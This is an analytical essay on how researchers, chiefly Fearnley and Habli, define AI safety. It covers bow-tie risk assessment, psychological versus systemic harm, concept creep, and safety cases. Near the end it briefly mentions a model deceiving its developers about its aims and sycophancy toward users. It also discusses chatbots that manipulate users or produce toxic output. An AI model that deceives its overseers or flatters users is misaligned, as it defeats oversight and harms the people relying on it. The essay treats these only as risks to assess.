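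The definition establishes only what an assessor must consider. The harder task is deciding what is acceptable, and the draft gives no method for that. In his own paper, *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025), one of the draft's ten authors, writes that the decision depends on "acceptable risk to whom and given what else". Both questions matter for companion chatbots, for example. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) describes some evidence of better mood and a short-term reduction in loneliness, along with reports of emotional dependence, worsened symptoms and self-harm. An assessor can't multiply likelihood by severity to decide whether comforting many users justifies badly hurting a few.

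To show how an assessment might work, Fearnley and colleagues use a *bow-tie diagram*, a standard tool in safety engineering. The unwanted event goes in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Controls on the left should stop the event from happening, and controls on the right should limit the damage if it does. This is their example, laid out as a table:

| Causes | Preventive controls | Event | Reactive controls | Consequences |
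|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers monitor the system too little | More adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad outputs | The chatbot produces toxic output | Limits on how much a user can interact with it | Minor or major psychological harm |

An assessor using the diagram would check each control for weaknesses. For instance, if testers tried to provoke the chatbot only in English, it might still produce toxic output in Polish. Fuller diagrams label such weaknesses "escalation factors" and include further controls to deal with them. The reactive control in the example looks weak, because limiting further messages reduces repeated exposure but does nothing about what the user has already read.

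The diagram also suits toxic output better than the draft's other sources of harm, because toxic output is a single event that an engineer can place in the middle. Manipulation may take months, and none of the individual messages has to be objectionable. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) similarly criticises most existing tests for examining isolated responses, when the danger tends to build up over a conversation.

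The example also doesn't show that psychological harm suits these methods better than systemic harm. An engineer could draw an equally tidy bow-tie diagram for a recruitment system that rejects qualified women. The cause would be biased training data, and the consequences would be lost jobs and a wider pay gap. Comparing rejection rates before release would be the preventive control, and a right of appeal would be the reactive control.

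### Is psychological harm easier to measure?

Fearnley and colleagues say that assessing psychological harm would be "challenging but, we believe, feasible". They point to better data on mental health and to established questionnaires for measuring distress. Both make psychological harm easier to assess than harm to democracy. Psychologists can, for example, ask a thousand users how they feel before and after a month with a chatbot.

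Besides measuring distress, an assessor has to know how much of it the system caused and, ideally, predict it before release. Conversation logs are a poor guide. *It Is the Journey Not the Destination* (2026), an article in *JMIR Mental Health*, warns that people in very different mental states may use similar language, and that signs of illness in what people write don't correspond in any simple way to harm in their lives. It recommends following up users' sleep, behaviour and health, which would require clinicians as well as engineers.

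Some systemic harms are easier to measure than this. Suppose triage software misses 4% of serious cases among white patients and 8% among black patients. With enough reliable records, a tester can find the difference quickly and without interviewing anyone. Tracing its effect on racial inequality across a country would be much harder, but so would tracing a chatbot's effect on a country's mental health. In both cases, harms are harder to measure the further removed they are from what the system does.

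The draft includes burnout, even though Dora's effect on clinicians would be gradual and indirect, and would depend on how the hospital shared out the remaining work. These are the same features that supposedly make systemic harms impossible to assess.

Researchers have also tried to assess the larger systemic risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked more than 270 experts to judge the dangers, and published probability distributions for how severe the harms might be. Expert opinion is a much weaker basis for a safety case than a brake test, but engineers also rely on it when they have no accident data, and the study shows that systemic risks can be at least partly analysed. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) recommends a paper by Rismani and colleagues on using safety engineering frameworks to investigate social and ethical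 risks, a task that Fearnley and colleagues think existing methods could not handle.

Systemic harms could be matters of safety even if they were much harder to measure. Asbestos was dangerous before anyone could estimate how many people it would kill. Environmental damage is often slow, diffuse and political, yet the draft mentions that engineers brought it into safety assessments by working with outside specialists.

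A narrower version of the argument is sound. Engineers shouldn't certify what they can't support with evidence, so a safety case shouldn't promise that a chatbot is harmless to democracy. This doesn't show that harm to democracy is irrelevant to safety, but it is a reason to state the limits of the certificate and perhaps to ask someone else to examine the rest.

### Should "AI safety" cover every harm?

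The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini take nearly the opposite view. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), they propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. This definition covers work on bias, invasions of privacy and economic harm, as well as terrorism and rogue AI systems. It mostly excludes work on whether a government may legitimately use AI, or on how AI could improve people's lives, because that work doesn't aim to reduce harm.

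They want a definition of AI safety that explains why the field's main projects belong together and helps reduce harm. For both reasons, they reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. That idea would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power, which nobody can do with a hazard analysis. It could also lead funders and governments to ignore people who know how to prevent a harm but don't use engineering methods.

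Fearnley and colleagues could answer that Harding and Kirk-Giannini are defining a research field, whereas *Risk of What?* is about assessing a particular system. An assessment need not cover every harm the field studies, just as a heart surgeon need not check a patient's teeth. This answer would reconcile much of the two papers if the draft dealt only with assessments. But Fearnley and colleagues also define "AI safety" and say which risks researchers should prioritise, and the two papers conflict on those points.

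Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical argument relies on an untested prediction that, under a broad definition, people would choose projects according to how much harm each would prevent. Albergotti expects a broad definition to cause political quarrels that make all the work harder. Both outcomes are possible, and the result may differ between a university department and a government agency.

Seth Lazar, whose work on predictive justice Fearnley has recommended, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, argued in the journal *Science* in 2023 that AI safety work should cover social harms. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar describes the article as an argument against a narrowly technical approach. He and Nelson want researchers to study an AI system as part of the social system around it, and they count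 threats to human rights, social justice and democracy among the risks that safety work should reduce.

Fearnley and colleagues already accept half of this in the draft, where they say that nobody can judge a system's safety without looking at its users and social setting. They can consistently add that social conditions matter as causes of harm without being harms that the assessment covers. For example, if a skin-cancer detector trained mostly on pale skin misses tumours on dark skin, the bias leads to physical harm and belongs in the safety case. Habli similarly says in his own paper that assessors should consider social harms systematically and integrate them into safety assurance "where causally relevant".

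This position is hard to defend because the threshold for psychological harm is low. Being upset is enough to meet it, and people who lose a job or a loan to a biased system are usually upset. Fearnley and colleagues suggest that automated systems probably caused psychological harm when they falsely accused people of owing money or led to wrongful arrests. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lists unfairness and bias as one of the main types of emotional harm from AI. If counting distress brings discrimination back into the assessment, it also brings back much of the work that the draft was trying to keep out.

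One fix would be to count only distress that arises from dealing with the system directly. This would include distress from toxic chatbots and most manipulation, but generally exclude distress over rejected loan applications. It would also exclude Dora's effect on clinicians, so the draft would have to give up one of its three sources of harm.

### Safe systems and ethical systems

In the draft, Fearnley and colleagues distinguish safe AI from ethical AI by the harms each concerns. Safety covers physical and psychological harm, while ethics also covers social, moral, cultural, political and economic harms. They conclude that "we might consider safe AI systems as a subset of ethical AI systems", and add that dealing with physical and psychological harm is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be ethically acceptable.

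These two statements are inconsistent. If safety is necessary for being ethical, ethical systems are a subset of safe ones. Suppose a bank's software offers women worse loans and they never find out. It injures and distresses nobody, so it is safe by the draft's definition, but it isn't ethical.

The mistake probably comes from switching between harms and systems. The harms that concern safety are a subset of the harms that concern ethics. But a system must avoid more harms to count as ethical than to count as safe, so ethical systems are a subset of safe systems. Safety and ethics are still distinct after this correction. The correction matters in practice because a buyer who took the original wording literally would treat a safety certificate as proof that a product was ethical.

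A harder problem is that "acceptable" is an ethical word. A driverless car might pose a low risk on average but be twice as likely to hit people in wheelchairs. The harm is physical, so it clearly belongs in a safety assessment, but whether the risk is acceptable depends partly on whether it is fair for wheelchair users to bear twice the risk others do. Habli accepts this in his own paper. He calls it "counterproductive" to consider safety in isolation from fairness, and treats the safety argument as one part of a larger ethical argument.

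## How does she say the meaning of AI safety has changed?

The draft of *Risk of What?* recommended which harms a safety assessment should cover. Nine months later, Fearnley published a second paper on the subject, this time with Habli alone. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that "safety" now covers far more in discussions of AI than it did in engineering. They try to describe this change without saying whether it is good. The paper appeared in October 2025 in the proceedings of AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. York posted her recorded presentation of it the next month as *Understanding concept creep in safe AI* (2025).

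### Haslam's theory

Concept creep is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. He introduced it in *Concept Creep* (2016), using abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice as case studies.

In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. The word has since spread to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning, online abuse and the conduct of adults at work. Haslam calls this *horizontal* creep. The word has also undergone *vertical* creep, spreading to milder behaviour, so that an incident can count even if it happens only once, is unintended or is aimed at a boss.

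Haslam thinks concept creep has mixed results. Haslam, Tse and De Deyne (2021) point out in *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* that calling a serious gambling problem an addiction makes new kinds of help possible. But wider concepts may make people oversensitive to minor harms and may trivialise severe ones. Haslam suggests that concepts may creep because people have become more preoccupied with vulnerability, and because violence has fallen, so people apply the old words to milder threats. Fearnley and Habli add technology as a cause. AI has produced new harms, such as deepfakes, that people need words for, and its reach may have made researchers, governments and the public more sensitive to risk.

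### Where they start from

To show that the concept of AI safety has widened, Fearnley and her co-authors compare it with an earlier meaning of safety from safety science, where a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment.

They give three reasons for this choice. First, many researchers describe AI safety as an extension or special case of safety science and borrow its methods. Second, the definition underlies standards that industry and regulators use, such as IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. Third, people in safety science broadly agree on what "safety" means, so their definition is a clear point of comparison. The third reason is one of convenience, since people who now talk about AI safety may have started with a different definition, however clear this one is.

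### New kinds of harm

Fearnley and Habli cite official and academic statements, mostly from 2023, as evidence that safety has crept horizontally to systemic injustice. A discussion paper for that year's AI Safety Summit listed bias and disruption to labour markets among the harms to assess. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, asked the British government for an "expansive" definition of safety. Its own list of harms ran from car crashes to the erosion of democratic institutions and poor working conditions in the AI supply chain. Fearnley and Habli claim only that safety engineers used to treat injustice as secondary, if they considered it at all.

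They also count existential risk as horizontal creep, citing organisations and researchers who describe AI safety as preventing long-term catastrophe. One is Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and fears that humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

Existential risk may not be a new kind of harm, because extinction consists of deaths, and engineers have always tried to prevent deaths. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and autonomy, and of humanity's capacity to create value and meaning. Their answer holds for a future in which machines run everything and people live on in good health, since nothing there would count as harm in a conventional safety case. But extinction is still the worst case of a harm the old definition already covered. It isn't an example of vertical creep either, because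 vertical creep is an expansion towards milder harms.

Extinction does seem new in how hard it is to assess. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe that an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinitely severe, however unlikely it was. They turn to the British principle of making risks "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a developer may stop adding precautions when any others would cost grossly more than they gained. I doubt this solves the problem, because if the severity really is infinite, no precaution that makes the catastrophe less likely can be too expensive.

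### Milder harms

Fearnley and Habli say that safety science counted bodily injury and severe psychological damage as harms to health. They argue that safety in AI now also covers moods, emotions and general wellbeing. They cite researchers who want safety tests to cover hate speech and sexual content, or a chatbot's effect on users' "emotional wellbeing". They also cite Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, but they again use the wording of the 2021 proposal, which set a lower threshold than the adopted text.

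They suggest that much of this change comes from concern for vulnerable people. Safety standards have long made special provision for some groups, as with children's toys. But a chatbot adapts to the person using it, and a remark that most people would shrug off could hurt someone who is already depressed.

They misreport one figure, writing that a study found a worse mental state in over 34.4% of "participants" who regularly talked to character-based chatbots. The figure comes from *EmoAgent* by Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), which had no human participants. Qiu and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o play patients with depression, delusions or psychosis. These simulated patients talked to four characters on Character.AI, including the Joker and a "Possessive Demon", while another program steered some of the conversations towards sensitive subjects. The model answered a psychiatric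 questionnaire in the patient's role before and after each conversation, and any rise in the score counted as deterioration.

The 34.4% is the lowest average they report, for depression in one of two conversation styles. Three simulated patients each had eight conversations with each of four characters, so 34.4% is 33 of 96 conversations. Fearnley and Habli add that deterioration was especially common in vulnerable users, but every simulated patient had a disorder, so there was no comparison group.

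The mistake only slightly weakens the claim that the meaning of AI safety has changed, because Qiu and colleagues do treat mental health as a matter of safety. It weakens the explanation for the change more, because Fearnley and Habli say that researchers and regulators widened their idea of health in response to findings like this one, and a simulation is weak evidence of what chatbots do to people.

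### What the widening leads to

Fearnley and Habli decline to call the change progress or regress, but they say one benefit is broader risk management, which can reveal how different harms interact. For instance, an assessor who looked at a chatbot's effect on users' moods as well as its factual errors might notice that lonely users were the most likely to follow its bad medical advice.

They also expect better safety cases. Because "safe" can now mean several things, developers have to say which harms they have considered, why those harms matter and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. But this benefit comes more from clearing up the confusion than from widening the meaning of "safe", since developers would have less need to spell this out if they all used the engineers' definition.

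The first problem is conflict within the field. Tasioulas and Albergotti complain that safety now includes everything, and there is also a backlash against existential risk. Many people associate existential risk with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good, and with longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Some researchers on safe AI don't want to be associated with either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe similar tensions between AI safety and AI ethics. They distinguish four responses: confrontation, disengagement, coexistence in separate compartments, and "critical bridging", which they study most closely.

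Calling more qualities "safety" also creates more chances for *safetywashing*, which means misrepresenting improvements in a model's general abilities as improvements in safety. If a company counts accuracy on medical questions as a safety score, for example, a more capable model will probably score higher, and the company can advertise it as safer without having done anything to stop people misusing it. Fearnley and Habli take the idea from Ren and colleagues and give no example of a company doing it.

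They want to keep some distinction between safety and neighbouring fields such as ethics and governance, partly to make clear who is responsible for what. They warn that the word becomes useless in practice if everything is a safety issue, but that a definition limited to the engineering tradition may miss real harms. They ask researchers, practitioners and policymakers to say explicitly what they mean by safety.

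That request is modest and easy to follow. A government institute could announce that its safety work covers bioweapons and cyberattacks but not bias. This would prevent misunderstandings but wouldn't settle the disputes, because the field's boundaries, as Fearnley and Habli say, affect funding, influence and regulation. People who work on bias would still have good reason to object to being left out.

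### A change over time, or a difference between groups?

Haslam's theory is about how a concept changes over time. Fearnley and Habli take the earlier meaning from safety engineers and most of the later usage from governments, campaigners, philosophers and AI researchers, many of whom may never have held the engineers' view. The difference they describe may therefore be between groups rather than a change over time. Haslam and colleagues make the same distinction in their own field, writing that studies of how broadly different people understand a concept "do not address concept creep directly".

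The objection is strongest for existential risk. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who were worried about existential risk from the start. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, goes back further, to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that machines might come to dominate people. For this community, fairness was added later to a subject that began with extinction. Yudkowsky was also complaining about creep, but from this different starting point, when he told Albergotti that preventing AI from killing everyone and making sure that banks' AI systems give fair loans should have different names.

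Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", something that different communities can work on together without agreeing on a definition. This idea fits much of Fearnley and Habli's evidence at least as well as creep does, because some of the rival meanings are no wider than the engineers' one. For example, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticises AI developers for treating a system as safe when it does what they intended, although a system can do that and still be dangerous.

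Fearnley and Habli partly concede the point in their first footnote, where they say they consider the shift from safety in general to AI safety in particular as well as change over time. But a difference between the two settings is creep in Haslam's sense only if someone's usage changed.

Safety engineers show signs of this. Habli, in his own paper, defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI. He leaves the kind of harm open and mentions physical, psychological and social harm. Feakins and colleagues write that hazards in safety assurance now include "increasingly some psychological harm". These papers are better evidence of creep than a government report because they concern one discipline, although Habli is an author of both.

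The other weakness is that Fearnley and Habli rely on examples they chose, whereas researchers in Haslam's tradition often count how words are used across many texts. One study searched about 800,000 psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2018 and found that "addiction" had become less closely associated with substances and more with activities such as gaming.

Counting can also disprove a plausible story. In *Have the concepts of 'anxiety' and 'depression' been normalized or pathologized?*, Xiao, Baes and colleagues (2023) expected that both words had come to be used for milder experiences. They scored the five words on either side of each use for unpleasantness and intensity, and tracked this average severity from 1970 to 2018. It rose in both psychology abstracts and general American texts. In the abstracts, "anxiety" increasingly appeared near clinical words such as "disorder" and "symptom".

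Nobody seems to have done this for "safety" in AI. *Whose Safety?* (2026) comes closest, by counting AI safety papers by topic. Work on understanding models fell from 55.9% of those papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending or limiting models rose from 18% to 60%. But the count measures what researchers study, and it classes fairness and privacy as ethics from the outset, so it couldn't show either topic moving into safety.

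A better test would follow the word through one community's publications, such as several decades of safety engineering proceedings. It couldn't rely on average severity alone, because more talk of extinction would raise the average while more talk of low mood would lower it. It should also allow for the possibility that the concept has narrowed. The British institute that Fearnley and Habli quote on societal harms has since replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", and they mention the new name without asking whether it counts against their account.

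### How the paper differs from the draft

In the draft, Fearnley and colleagues recommended a threshold for psychological harm so low that even passing frustration could meet it. In the later paper, Fearnley and Habli give lowering the threshold as an example of vertical creep and don't say whether it is a good idea. They also attribute to other people the draft's objection that systemic harms would overload the discipline. The papers don't contradict each other on this, since the later one describes a trend rather than making a recommendation. But it doesn't cite the draft, so someone who read only the later paper wouldn't know that Fearnley and Habli had recently taken a position.

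The draft and the later paper also start from different definitions of safety. In the draft, conventional safety engineering dealt with physical harm, and burnout among clinicians was a proposed addition. In the later paper, the traditional definition already includes "severe psychological damage, such as trauma and cognitive burnout". The type of creep depends on the starting definition. If engineers used to count only physical harm, adding psychological harm is horizontal creep because it is a new kind of harm. If they already counted severe psychological harm, including milder distress is vertical creep.

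The paper also describes no drawback specific to vertical creep, the change the draft had recommended, but research in Haslam's tradition suggests one. According to Xiao and colleagues, experiments indicate that a broader meaning of "trauma" can lead people to judge trauma as less severe and less important to society. If "unsafe" came to include chatbots that are merely annoying, people might take the word less seriously when a chatbot was dangerous. Fearnley and Habli mention this kind of dilution when they introduce Haslam's theory, but don't apply it to AI safety.

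### Safety cases at York

By December 2026 the paper seems to have drawn little published response. The clearest citation is in the 2026 paper by Feakins and colleagues, who work with Fearnley at SAINTS. They criticise the safety cases that AI developers and alignment researchers have proposed for the most capable models. They argue that too many of these rely on tests that found nothing wrong with the finished model. By contrast, aircraft makers also have to show that they made careful decisions throughout the design.

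Their worked example addresses the catastrophic side of the wider meaning. Its main claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The supporting arguments deal with a model that deceives its developers about its aims, and with one that could help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also discuss psychological harm, which could result from sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They point out that some definitions of catastrophe would exclude psychological harm, and the worked example does not cover it.

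York's general template for AI safety cases, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), dates from earlier that year. It names psychological as well as physical harm among the concerns about AI, and cites the draft of *Risk of What?*. It treats privacy and equity as separate ethical principles, to be balanced against safety. This division is close to the one the draft proposed, and it gives "safety" a narrower meaning than the usage Fearnley and Habli describe. An engineer following the template would examine a biased recruitment system mainly under ethics.
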